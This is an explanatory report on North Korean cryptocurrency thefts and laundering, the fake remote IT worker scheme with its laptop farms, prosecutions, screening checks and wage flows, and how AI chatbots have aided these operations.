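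A shortfall worth a little over $20,000 halted most of the network for several days, while the laundering of a $6.3 billion theft did not. The halt is strong evidence that the network can stop and that its operators have some control over when it restarts. It is weaker evidence that they could refuse only the stolen coins. To do that, enough operators would have to agree on a list of addresses and keep updating it as the launderers opened new wallets every 25 seconds. These difficulties are serious, but even a partial block would help investigators.

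Chad Barraford, one of THORChain's founders, said in a video in late November that 98 percent of its trading served people's "own individual financial freedom and liberty", and that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. The 98 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the Binance money. For $600 million to be only 2 percent of trading, THORChain would have had to handle $30 billion over the same period. He may have meant a much longer period.

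His second claim is partly right. The $600 million is at most about a sixth of the Binance money that was still free to move, so the launderers either had other routes or had left most of it where it was. But even a delay can help. Investigators froze so much of the Binance money because they acted before the thieves could convert it. THORChain also has a modest financial reason to keep the trade, since TRM Labs estimates that it earned up to $1 million in fees from the Binance money.

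### Estimating the net take

Those fees come to well under 1 percent of the money swapped. North Korea's larger cost is the discount it gives the people who buy the coins. A simple estimate of its net take is

net take = (gross take − amount frozen) × (1 − discount).

No public source gives the discount for either theft. Chainalysis found that buyers who know funds are illicit pay 10 to 20 percent below the normal exchange rate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Money Launderers Drive Global Ecosystem Worth $82bn*. That range describes a market used by all sorts of criminals, and coins from a famous theft that the FBI is tracking might sell for less.

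CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion* gives a similar result for North Korea in particular. It covers about $1.8 billion that security researcher Taylor Monahan attributes to thefts from Bybit, DMM Bitcoin, WazirX and other exchanges. If the thieves laundered $1.5 billion of that, they lost about a sixth to fees and freezes combined, so the discount alone would be a little smaller.

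The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gave a much lower estimate in February 2022, when it said that North Korea got only a third of the coins' value in some transactions. RUSI's *Crypto crash threatens North Korea's stolen funds* (2022) quotes the researcher Aaron Arnold comparing the trade to selling a stolen Van Gogh. The think tank's estimate is still useful as a pessimistic case, but it is nearly five years old and covers only some deals. The laundering business has grown much larger since then, and more competition among buyers should have improved the price North Korea gets.

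| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Gross take | $1.44 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Frozen or seized | $0.04 billion | $2.85 billion |
| Left to sell | $1.40 billion | $3.45 billion |
| Net take at a 10% discount | $1.26 billion | $3.11 billion |
| Net take at a 20% discount | $1.12 billion | $2.76 billion |
| Net take if buyers pay one-third | $0.47 billion | $1.15 billion |

With a discount of 10 to 20 percent, North Korea keeps 78 to 87 percent of the Bybit haul and 44 to 49 percent of the Binance haul. The Binance result depends far more on the discount than on which estimate of the frozen funds is used. Putting the frozen amount at $2.7 billion instead of $2.85 billion adds about $120 million to $135 million, while selling at one-third of face value instead of at a 20 percent discount subtracts $1.6 billion.

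The table values the coins at the time of the theft. If North Korea holds bitcoin for a year before selling, a rise or fall in the price could outweigh the whole discount. The table also assumes that North Korea bears the loss from every freeze. If it sold some coins before a company froze them, the launderers took that loss and North Korea's net take would be higher. The Binance estimate has a more basic problem because most of the sales probably haven't happened yet, and companies may freeze more of the money as it reaches them.

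### How quickly the money becomes usable

Cashing out once seemed likely to limit how much stolen cryptocurrency North Korea could spend. Shortly after the Bybit theft, CoinDesk calculated from TRM Labs' figures that North Korea had needed to convert an average of at least $51 million a month since 2017, and noted that converting billions isn't easy.

The Bybit launderers worked much faster than that. The Defiant's *North Korean Hackers Have Laundered Over $1 Billion Stolen From Bybit* reported that more than 80 percent of the money had disappeared into decentralised platforms and the hands of Chinese launderers in under six months. Owen and També note that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team said all of it had become ordinary currency by September 2025, which can't be literally true because 3 percent was frozen or seized. Public evidence about individual brokers covers only a fraction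 of the total. DL News reports that a partner in Hong Kong helped convert more than $100 million linked to Bybit, or about 7 percent of the Bybit haul, and that Russian brokers cashed out at least $60 million in stolen assets.

If the monitoring team is roughly right, the launderers converted about $200 million a month. At that pace, they would need about a year and a half to convert the $3.45 billion left from Binance. This is consistent with Redbord's comment to Reuters, republished by AsiaOne, that the laundering could take months or even years. The launderers could go faster if they found enough buyers. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The Binance money would be about a fifth of that, though not all of those networks will want coins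 that the FBI is looking for.

North Korea can wait to sell, and it doesn't need to sell everything. The whole Binance haul was worth about a sixth of the country's estimated annual economic output. Even the table's pessimistic figure of $1.15 billion is close to the value, before freezes and fees, of all the cryptocurrency that the monitoring team says North Korea stole in 2024.

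## How does a disguised North Korean get and keep a Western job?

A North Korean IT worker usually gets a Western job by applying under the name of a real person, often an American victim of identity theft. Facilitators then keep the employer's laptop running in a home known as a laptop farm and pass on the wages. Most hiring checks test whether an identity is real, so they can miss an applicant who is using someone else's.

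### One placement, from name to payday

The worker first needs a name that will pass a background check. Fortune describes workers who build each false applicant around a real identity and add a detailed LinkedIn profile. Many of these workers live in groups of four or five in China or Russia. Some identities come from dealers. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen American identities that North Koreans used to get work at 40 US companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. A US judge sentenced him to five years in prison in February 2026. Other identities come from people who rent out their own.

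The employer then interviews someone it believes to be the person on the résumé. That may be the North Korean worker, but the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) says the workers also pay Americans to appear in interviews, and freelancers in South Asia or West Africa to attend interviews or send out as many applications as they can. The person named on the résumé, the person interviewed and the person who writes the code may all be different.

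After making an offer, the employer ships a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* describes two men who received such laptops, Matthew Knoot in Nashville and Erick Prince in New York. They installed software that let people elsewhere use the laptops, and each received an 18-month prison sentence. Other facilitators attach a small device that lets someone abroad see the screen and control the keyboard and mouse. Either way, the employer correctly sees its laptop on an American home internet connection.

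The worker then does the job. Fortune reports that these employees write and test code, join team meetings and chat with colleagues on Slack. Those in East Asia work through the night to keep American office hours. The manager believes the company has hired an ordinary remote programmer, and the work itself may give no reason to doubt it.

The employer sends wages to an account that it believes belongs to the employee, but a facilitator often controls the account and transfers the money abroad. The employer also reports the wages to the tax authorities, so the person whose identity was stolen appears to have earned money they never received.

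### Christina Chapman's house in Arizona

Christina Chapman hosted laptops and handled wages for one of the largest groups of workers that US prosecutors have uncovered. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that she helped them get jobs at 309 US companies, including a major television network, a carmaker and an aerospace manufacturer. The workers used 68 stolen identities, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million.

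Chapman received the companies' laptops at her home in Litchfield Park. When investigators searched it in October 2023, they seized more than 90. She had kept notes with the laptops recording the company and identity each one belonged to, which would have given investigators a list of victims. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including several shipments to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

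She also received the wages, some as payroll cheques in the victims' names, which she forged, and some as direct deposits into her own accounts. She then transferred the proceeds overseas.

The workers used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 companies, an average of four or five companies per identity. An employer looking only at its own personnel records could not see that the same "person" was working elsewhere.

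The workers targeted some companies specifically and collected their job postings. They also tried and failed to get jobs at Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, according to AZPM, an Arizona public broadcaster. Federal agencies vet applicants more thoroughly than most companies do, which may be why the workers failed, though prosecutors haven't given a reason.

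In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. He also ordered her to give up about $284,600 that she was due to pass on to the North Koreans, and to pay another $176,850, which Fortune (2025) reports is what she had charged for her help. Her fees came to only about 1 percent of what the scheme brought in, though she was the part of the operation that American police could most easily reach.

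### How KnowBe4 noticed

KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff to recognise deception, hired a North Korean as a software engineer in 2024. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) gives the company's account. Its recruiters checked references, interviewed the applicant by video four times and confirmed that the face matched the photograph on the application. The photograph turned out to be an AI-altered stock picture. The background check came back clear because the name belonged to a real American.

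KnowBe4 sent the new employee a Mac, which began loading malware as soon as it arrived. Security software raised the first alerts at 9:55 p.m. on 15 July. When the security staff got in touch, the employee blamed the alerts on a guide to fixing a slow router, said a phone call was impossible and then stopped replying. At about 10:20 p.m. the staff cut the laptop off from the company's systems. KnowBe4 says it lost no data, partly because it gives new employees very limited access.

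Detection therefore took about 25 minutes from the first alert, but the hiring process had raised no alert at all. The speed also depended on the worker's behaviour, since an employee who had simply started writing code would have given the security software much less to find. In the Ohio case that prosecutors announced in October 2026, the alleged scheme ran for about six years.

Afterwards, KnowBe4 found signs that it could have caught sooner. The background check contained inconsistent names, and the company may have relied on email to verify references. Sjouwerman also lists as a warning sign a laptop delivery address that differs from the employee's supposed home. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, and KnowBe4 recognised the pattern only after the malware prompted it to investigate.

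### The Ohio charges and the Texas searches

On 13 October 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment in Ohio and a series of searches in Texas (*Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker*, 2026).

The indictment charges 14 people. Police have arrested the two Americans among them, Michael James Bostelle of Pennsylvania and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo of Texas. Ten are in China, and the names of the other two remain sealed. Prosecutors say the group used stolen or invented identities between 2019 and about July 2025 to hold jobs at more than 70 companies in 17 states and the District of Columbia. They say the jobs brought in more than $3 million.

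Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, reports that Bostelle allegedly lent his name and a fraudulent driving licence to help a worker get a job. Pena allegedly hosted laptops under several names and received about $190,000 from five employers. A third man, Trey Michael Nolte of Ohio, allegedly kept roughly two dozen laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names. The Straits Times' *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown* (2026) adds that Nolte allegedly recruited and trained Bostelle and other Americans. Prosecutors have not charged Nolte, nor have they explained why not. No court has yet tested these claims.

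In Texas, the FBI searched or took other action at more than 40 homes between 21 and 25 September. Across the whole operation it seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices, around 100 of them in northern Texas. North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) quotes FBI official Joseph Rothrock as saying that each laptop potentially represents a company that hired a North Korean. The number of employers is probably well below 187, because that total includes the remote-control devices.

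It is unclear from reports whether the Ohio charges and the Texas searches are linked, and the Justice Department did not answer that question, according to Greig (2026), *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*. A link is plausible, since Pena lives in Texas and the Ohio prosecutors' office helped with the searches, but prosecutors announced no arrests over the seized laptops, according to Texas Public Radio's *FBI raids North Texas homes for alleged role in North Korean laptop* (2026). The $3 million figure comes from the Ohio indictment, although several headlines attribute it to the Texas laptop farms.

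### How long do the jobs last?

Court papers rarely show how long a worker kept a particular job, but the revenue per company allows a rough guess. Chapman's scheme brought in about $55,000 per company, and the one in the Ohio indictment about $43,000. The U.S. Department of Justice says Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang ran laptop farms that helped workers get jobs at more than 100 companies and generated over $5 million. That comes to about $50,000 per company.

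The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* describes the jobs in Chapman's case as six-figure roles. At $100,000 a year, $55,000 is a little over six months' pay, so the typical placement may last months rather than years, with a few long ones raising the average. Part-time contracts or wages that investigators missed would also lower the figure, so it is weak evidence about any single job.

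### Which checks catch applicants?

The FBI says no single sign reliably identifies these workers, because much of what they do looks like ordinary remote work. The most useful checks test whether the person at the keyboard is who and where they claim to be.

| Check | What it can reveal | How the workers have adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting past employers and schools directly | An invented career | Renting real people's professional accounts, with years of history |
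| Showing identity documents in person or live on camera | An applicant who doesn't match the documents | Paying Americans to appear, and even to take drug tests or give fingerprints |
| Comparing the delivery address with the employee's home | A laptop on its way to a facilitator | Recruiting helpers who lend both a name and a home |
| Looking for remote-control software or unusual hardware | Someone operating the laptop from elsewhere | Disguising the equipment as ordinary accessories |

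The first check comes from FBI advice of July 2025, which KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes* (2025) summarises. In a newer notice, the FBI says only that identity documents and live verification can "raise friction". An in-person meeting stops a worker in Pyongyang who has no helper. If an American stand-in attends, the meeting doesn't show who will do the work, so the employer has to keep checking that it is the same person. The FBI recommends repeating such checks throughout employment.

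Device signals are useful because they keep arriving after the worker is hired. According to Otto, CrowdStrike reported that since May 2026 the workers have been falsifying their equipment's identifiers, for instance to make a video device appear to be a webcam. But they have also used the same disguised device in several jobs. A security firm that protects many employers could notice the repetition, even though no single employer would see anything strange.

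The FBI also warns that aggressive screening can harm honest applicants. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 of 10,000 applicants are North Korean workers, and a check flags 90 percent of them but also 5 percent of everyone else. It will flag 18 North Koreans and about 500 honest applicants. If the company investigates only those who also fail a second, equally accurate check whose errors are independent of the first, it will investigate about 16 North Koreans and 25 honest applicants. Real warning signs are not fully independent, because an honest employee who travels a lot may set off several at once, but the gain from combining them can still be large.

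The FBI says lists of suspicious names are unreliable, can block qualified people from jobs and may hurt the identity-theft victims whose names are on them.

### Subcontractors, threats and new countries

Some workers now get the job and then pass the work to a freelancer, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, for a fraction of the salary. This lets one North Korean hold more jobs at once. It also makes the fraud harder to trace to North Korea, because an employer that looks for the laptop's real user may find a Pakistani programmer who doesn't know who the client is. The FBI argues that only North Korea organises employment fraud on a national scale. That makes North Korea a reasonable suspect, but an employer would need more evidence to be sure.

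Workers have also become more aggressive when employers dismiss them, and some threaten to publish stolen data. Greig reports that workers have hired people in the United States to turn up at victim companies, or at the homes of people who host their laptops, to intimidate them. The FBI says workers also try to recruit active-duty US military members to host laptops, and look for identities they could use to apply for jobs that require a security clearance.

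The workers have shifted their focus towards European companies, according to Google's threat intelligence team, cited in ITPro's *North Korean IT workers*. Greater awareness and more prosecutions in the United States may have prompted them to look elsewhere. In July 2026 the United States and ten allied nations issued a joint warning about the workers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Nearly all the detailed cases are still American, partly because US prosecutors publish so many indictments and press releases, so they are a poor guide to how many European employers the workers have deceived.

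### Why the Texas searches may not achieve much

CrowdStrike (2026) expects the operation to have a limited effect, mostly around the places that were searched. Its judgement carries some weight because the company helped the FBI with the operation and so had reason to present it as a success. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* also says researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived.

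One reason is that the workers no longer depend on a few large laptop farms. The FBI says they now use more homes with fewer laptops in each, and the results of successive searches are consistent with this. The figures for October 2024 and June 2025 come from The Record.

| Search | Sites | Devices | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's home, October 2023 | 1 | More than 90 | More than 90 |
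| Three states, October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 | About 9 |
| Fourteen states, June 2025 | 21 | About 137 | 6 or 7 |
| Texas, September 2026 | More than 40 | About 187 | Fewer than 5 |

The comparison is rough because Chapman's farm was exceptionally large, some counts include remote-control devices as well as laptops, and a few of the Texas homes may have held no equipment. Still, the FBI visited almost twice as many sites as in June 2025 but seized only about a third more equipment.

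The seizures also affected only a small part of the workforce. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's estimates for early 2025 add up to between 1,450 and 3,200 IT workers. Even if each device seized in Texas had been a different worker's only laptop, the operation would have interrupted the work of 6 to 13 percent of them. Many workers hold several jobs, so the real share of jobs was probably lower. The workers were abroad and could start applying again with a new name and address.

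Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Otto that disruption is still worthwhile because each seized laptop and exposed facilitator makes the scheme more expensive to run. He is probably right, but there is little sign so far that the extra cost has stopped the scheme. Six weeks after the searches, WFMD's *North Korea’s fake IT worker scheme takes dangerous turn* (2026) reported that one security company was finding one or two suspected cases a day. Without the company's figure from before the searches, we can't tell whether the number had fallen.

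Prison sentences might have a more lasting effect if they frightened off facilitators. Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth people sentenced in five months for running US laptop farms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. But the North Korean workers look for Americans who are short of money and advertise the task as a simple freelance job. Some who accept don't know that they are working for North Korea, so the threat of prison may not deter them.

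## What do the fake workers earn, and what access do they gain?

The average North Korean IT worker abroad earns about $10,000 a month, and the state takes most of it. A group of governments estimates that the workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, but the published figures for headcount and pay support only the bottom of that range. The jobs also give workers access to source code, personal data and sometimes cryptocurrency. Some have robbed or blackmailed their employers, though nobody knows how many.

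### Pay, quotas and the worker's share

Each team has a manager who is responsible for its earnings. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports a quota of at least $10,000 a month for each worker, which is about what the average worker abroad earns. The best can make $100,000. Managers seem to adjust the target to the person, since one manager in Russia set goals ranging from $3,500 to $100,000 a month.

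One American job at $120,000 a year would just meet the quota. Many jobs pay less or end within months, so workers often hold several at once. Choe Kum Song, a worker in Laos, had jobs with at least three US companies in June 2024. Workers for Ryugyong Technology Company, a front for the department that oversees North Korea's missiles, held jobs at more than eight firms in five countries.

The amount a single employer pays varies widely. One worker in Laos, using a Ukrainian's identity, probably earned more than €200,000 from a European manufacturer in about a year. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 64 US companies paid $943,069 in the scheme that Erick Prince helped run from New York, an average of less than $15,000 each. The four companies in Matthew Knoot's case in Nashville paid more than $250,000, an average of about $63,000 each.

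Workers normally have to give half their income to the organisation that sent them. Payments to the government, superiors and partners can take much of the rest. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team says some workers keep as little as 5 to 10 percent, which would be $500 to $1,000 from monthly earnings of $10,000. Some have to cover these payments with their own money.

### Where the $800 million figure comes from

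| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel of Experts | No later than April 2024 | $250 million to $600 million a year |
| Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | October 2025 | $350 million to $800 million in 2024 |
| US Treasury | March 2026 | Nearly $800 million in 2024 |

Gerut gives no date for the UN range, but the UN panel disbanded in April 2024, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The monitoring team's range is higher, yet the team says earnings fell modestly from 2023 to 2024. The difference between the ranges therefore probably comes from how the two bodies made their estimates, and is poor evidence that the scheme grew.

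The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, published on 12 March 2026, gives no source for "nearly $800 million". The figure covers the same year as the monitoring team's estimate and matches its upper end, and the United States is a member of the team. The Treasury most likely quoted only the upper end of that estimate, though it may have had separate intelligence.

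Much of the news coverage then dropped the lower figure. CBS News attributed "nearly $800 million" to US officials. In October, The Korea Daily's *North Korean Laptop Farm* (2026) put "$800M" in a headline about the Texas searches, although the estimate covers North Korean IT workers worldwide. Neither report adds evidence for the higher figure. CSIS, an American think tank, keeps the full range in *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*.

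### Checking the estimate by multiplication

A simple way to test the official figures is to work out

money reaching North Korea = number of workers × average yearly pay × share sent home.

The table uses the low and high ends of the monitoring team's headcount for early 2025 and the UN panel's highest figure from 2023. It assumes average pay of $120,000 a year for all workers, since those inside North Korea may earn about as much as those abroad. It shows two possible shares of that pay being handed over, because workers owe at least half but may give up 90 percent or more.

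| Number of workers | Total pay | If half goes home | If 90% goes home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,450 | $174 million | $87 million | $157 million |
| 3,200 | $384 million | $192 million | $346 million |
| 10,000 | $1.2 billion | $600 million | $1.08 billion |

Based on the team's headcount, the workers earn a total of $174 million to $384 million a year, before anyone else takes a share. That range barely overlaps with the team's estimate of $350 million to $800 million. To earn $800 million a year, 3,200 workers would have to average almost $21,000 a month each, about twice the reported figure.

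The estimate depends most on the number of workers. The highest headcount is nearly seven times the lowest, while raising the share from half to 90 percent multiplies the result by only 1.8. The team calls its headcount conservative, and the true number could be well above 3,200. Earning $800 million a year would take about 6,700 workers at $10,000 a month each.

Average pay is the next largest source of doubt. One team in Laos, run by North Korea's weapons research academy, probably earned about $1.2 million between March 2023 and June 2024, or $75,000 a month. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team names seven people connected with it. If they were the whole team, each would have brought in nearly $11,000 a month. But over the five years to mid-2024, the same team averaged about $42,000 a month. Some workers bring in far less. A contract to send 25 workers to a company in Vladivostok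 from early 2025 promised average pay of at least $1,200 a month.

The share sent home depends partly on how much facilitators keep. Knoot received $15,100, about 6 percent of what his four companies paid. In Japan, police found some helpers who kept about 10 percent, others who kept a quarter, and one who sent on only 30 million of 100 million yen. The 90 percent column is therefore a high estimate of North Korea's share, because a worker who pays a facilitator 10 percent and keeps 5 percent sends home only about 85 percent.

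The monitoring team may have payment records that justify a higher total, but it has not published its calculation or said whether "earned" means all the wages or only the part that reaches the state. Without these details, the lower half of its range is easier to defend than $800 million.

### How the wages travel home

On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned ten people and one organisation over the scheme. Most of the details concern teams in Russia. The amounts below come from *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026). No court has tested the allegations.

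| Person | Alleged role | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Six IT workers | Earned money for the First Financial and Technical Development Center, a North Korean company | At least $750,000 since 2025 |
| Kim Ki Hyok | Leads a team in Russia and makes sure it meets its earnings targets | At least $500,000 sent to North Korea since 2024 |
| Kim Hyo Dong | Leads another team | More than $100,000 transferred |
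| Ilya Boykov, a Russian | Exchanged cryptocurrency for Amnokgang, a North Korean IT company | About $3.5 million since 2024 |
| Vitold Obertas, a Russian | Laundered cryptocurrency for Amnokgang | At least $3.5 million since January 2025 |

Across these cases, employers pay wages into accounts in other people's names, and the worker or a helper often turns the money into cryptocurrency. A supervisor such as Kim Ki Hyok collects the team's earnings, and brokers such as Boykov and Obertas exchange cryptocurrency on behalf of the officials and companies above the teams. Workers have grown keener on cryptocurrency because Western payment companies keep blocking their wages and closing their accounts.

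The sums for individual workers and supervisors are modest. If the six workers were active from January 2025, they each earned at least $5,700 a month, a little over half the usual quota. Kim Ki Hyok's $500,000 over nearly three years is about $15,000 a month, or one and a half times the quota for a single worker. The Treasury gives minimum figures, so it may have traced only some of the payments.

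Sources give different figures for Obertas. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT Worker* (2026), which summarises the Treasury's announcement, reports nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency conversions and at least $1.25 million in other currency deals. Together these come to about $3.25 million, so the $3.5 million figure may be their sum, rounded up.

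The brokers' totals also shouldn't be counted entirely as wages. Amnokgang earlier moved money through Vietnam, where a businessman converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which puts the total at more than $2 million, says Amnokgang's IT workers directly generated less than 15 percent of it. The company also trades in military and commercial technology. If Boykov and Obertas handled a similar mix of money, at most about $500,000 of each man's $3.5 million was wages.

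Much of the money that IT workers earn in China goes through Chinese banks. Yu Pu Ung, a North Korean official in Shenyang who represents a bank under UN sanctions, processed nearly $4 million with Chinese bank cards in late 2023, including some for at least one IT worker. The monitoring team says its members gave China his address, passport details and account information in 2024, and that he was still doing business there in early 2025.

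Sanctions on individual brokers have a similar weakness. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned another Russian, Andreyev, for allegedly handling payments to the IT company Chinyong, CyberScoop reported. Boykov allegedly supported Alis, a front company for Chinyong, and had been laundering money since 2024. North Korea therefore seems to have had at least two brokers in the same network, so it could keep moving money after losing one.

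### What workers take from their employers

Programmers normally need to read their employer's source code, so an employee who copies it may seem to be just doing their job. In March 2025, China arrested a North Korean IT worker for allegedly stealing information about Chinese military technology. A team of IT workers from Kyonghung, which built gambling websites in China, took customers' account details from its clients' databases and sold personal data to third parties.

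Nobody knows how common such theft is. The U.S. Department of the Treasury says workers have stolen information "in certain instances", and CSIS says "in some cases". The security company CrowdStrike told Gerut that it identified 45 operations by the workers in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier, but that count includes people who were only drawing a salary. Workers have a good reason not to steal, because getting caught ends a job that may be paying the whole month's quota.

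Once fired, a worker no longer has a salary to protect. Dismissed workers used to recommend their other false identities to the same company, hoping to be rehired. Since late October 2024, the security company Mandiant has seen more of them threaten to publish their former employer's data or give it to a competitor. They have also targeted larger companies. The stolen data included source code for internal projects. Mandiant doesn't name any victims or say how many paid, so the public has good evidence that this extortion happens but can't tell how much it earns.

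Thefts of cryptocurrency are easier to count, because they appear on the public ledger. The largest known case is Munchables, a blockchain game that had probably hired at least one North Korean developer. In March 2024 the insider altered the game's programs and took ether worth $62.5 million. The thieves then couldn't move most of the money, because it was on a small blockchain called Blast, whose official exit had a 14-day waiting period, and the faster alternatives would carry no more than 3 ether at a time. They cashed out $6,220. The next day, after talking to Blast's founder, they gave the money back.

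The nine other thefts in 2024 that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team attributes to IT workers ranged from $200,000 to about $6 million, and two of them hit the same company, DeltaPrime. The nine amount to between three and six thefts per thousand workers, and they brought in $23 million, or 3 to 6 percent of the official estimate of wages for that year.

The true number may be higher. The team couldn't tell which North Korean group had carried out six of the thefts on its 2024 list. In its table, it attributes the $55 million theft from BTCTurk, a Turkish exchange, to TraderTraitor, but elsewhere it cites a private company that attributes the theft to IT workers. Counting that theft as the workers' would more than triple their total. In May 2024, UN monitors were looking at 11 thefts from that year worth $54.7 million and thought IT workers might have carried out many of them, according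 to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld.

### Do the workers let the hackers in?

The fake IT workers and the hackers know each other. The director of Kyonghung has ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which runs the main hacking units. The Bureau's 722 Liaison Office does both freelance programming and hacking. Workers at an animation studio in Dalian were in touch with known hackers and used many of the same helpers, including a Chinese man who lent his identity to both.

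In one case, IT workers and hackers seem to have worked on the same attack. In early 2024, an IT manager named Sin Chong Min built a cryptocurrency game designed to steal players' passwords and coins. Microsoft had separately linked the same game to Moonstone Sleet, a North Korean hacking group. This is strong evidence that they cooperated, but Sin was attacking the public and had no employer's access to pass on.

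There is much less evidence that workers pass their access to an employer's systems on to the hackers. Gerut writes that some share intelligence to help the hackers steal data or organise thefts, but doesn't name a case. As far as investigators have established, the hackers got into Bybit, DMM Bitcoin, Drift and Binance without a planted employee, though for Binance this relies on the company's own account of the October 2026 theft. In each theft, they deceived, or probably deceived, someone who already worked for the company or a supplier.

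The Munchables theft suggests that cooperation between IT workers and hackers has limits. TraderTraitor had years of experience laundering stolen coins, yet the insider gave up $62.5 million within a day because the thieves couldn't move it. They may have had no quick way to reach TraderTraitor, or they may not have wanted to share, since most IT workers earn money for a different ministry from the one that runs the hackers. An employer who discovers a North Korean worker should still assume that others may have the same access, because being wrong could do so much damage.

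### Wages compared with theft

At the average wage, 3,200 workers would need nearly four years to earn the roughly $1.5 billion that TraderTraitor stole from Bybit in a few minutes. But thefts on that scale are rare. Global Sanctions reports that, according to the US State Department, North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Without Bybit, the total would have been somewhat over $500 million, which is within the range of estimates for the workers' combined annual wages.

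Wages also depend less on any one success. When a worker loses a job, the state loses perhaps $10,000 a month until the worker finds another, but thousands of other jobs keep paying. The weak point is the facilitators, because many workers may rely on the same one. Oleksandr Didenko, the Ukrainian identity seller, had helped at least 300 North Koreans when Polish police arrested him in 2024. Soon afterwards, workers at at least two US companies lost their jobs because they could no longer reach the laptops he managed.

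## What has AI added to the operations?

The evidence that AI has helped North Korea is clearer for its IT workers than for its thieves. The workers use chatbots to write applications, answer interview questions and do the job itself. Hackers use the same tools to study targets, write messages and improve malware, but no public evidence shows that a large theft depended on them. Elliptic, which traced the money from the Binance theft, saw only ordinary automation, though some experts had suspected AI because the attack was complex and the money moved fast.

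### Getting a job and doing it

The companies that run AI models have the most direct evidence, because they can see what their users ask for. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a threat report on North Korean workers who had used Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies. They used it to invent work histories, complete coding tests and then write the code their employers were paying for. Some appeared unable to write basic code or a professional message in English without help. North Korea used to spend years training each worker, and Anthropic concluded that AI had removed that bottleneck.

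Anthropic could see what the workers asked its chatbot to do, but not what they could have done without it. Good programmers also ask chatbots simple questions to save time. The conclusion about training is hard to reconcile with the state's practice of sending gifted students to elite universities. North Korea may have added less able workers to a well-trained core, or some of the accounts may have belonged to the foreign freelancers who do the work for a fraction of the salary. A chatbot does the same job as those freelancers for much less money.

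In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that were probably part of the fake IT worker scheme. Their users had generated CVs and invented people to act as references. They had also asked for answers to interview questions and, once hired, for excuses for avoiding video calls and working odd hours. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that workers were using AI to put their own photographs into stolen identity documents. In March 2026 it described workers using AI to summarise job advertisements and tailor fake applicants to them.

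There is less evidence of workers faking a face and voice live on camera. As of 2025, Microsoft had seen them try voice-changing software but had not itself seen them combine it with false video. KnowBe4's new engineer got through four video interviews in 2024 with only an AI-altered photograph on the application. The workers also still pay Americans to appear in interviews, which they would have little reason to do if false faces worked reliably.

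### Research, messages and malware

Google has caught several North Korean hacking teams using its Gemini models. In November 2025 it reported that CryptoCore had asked Gemini for information about cryptocurrency wallets, for messages in Spanish and for code to steal coins. TraderTraitor had used Gemini to write code and research flaws in software. In February 2026 Google reported that another team, known for posing as recruiters, had used Gemini to profile defence and security companies and look up particular technical jobs and salaries.

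These requests are good evidence that the hackers use AI, but they don't show how much it helped. The same teams could already write malware and find engineers on LinkedIn. AI probably saves them time, and it lets them write fluent messages in languages they don't speak.

The operations also don't seem to need faked faces. FaceStealer, the fake video call scheme, still relies mostly on real recordings. Suspected deepfakes can be hard to confirm. In February 2026, Google's security company, Mandiant, described a victim who thought the chief executive on a call was a deepfake, but its investigators could not recover evidence to check this.

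AI could matter more for finding flaws in the programs that hold money on a blockchain. In spring 2026 Binance estimated that an AI-powered attack cost about $1.22 per program on average and projected that this would fall by 22 percent every two months, which would bring it to about 27 cents after a year. The $1.22 appears to be the cost of attempting to attack one program, since most attempts would find nothing to steal. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, exploited 72.2 percent of the flaws in one test but detected only about half as many.

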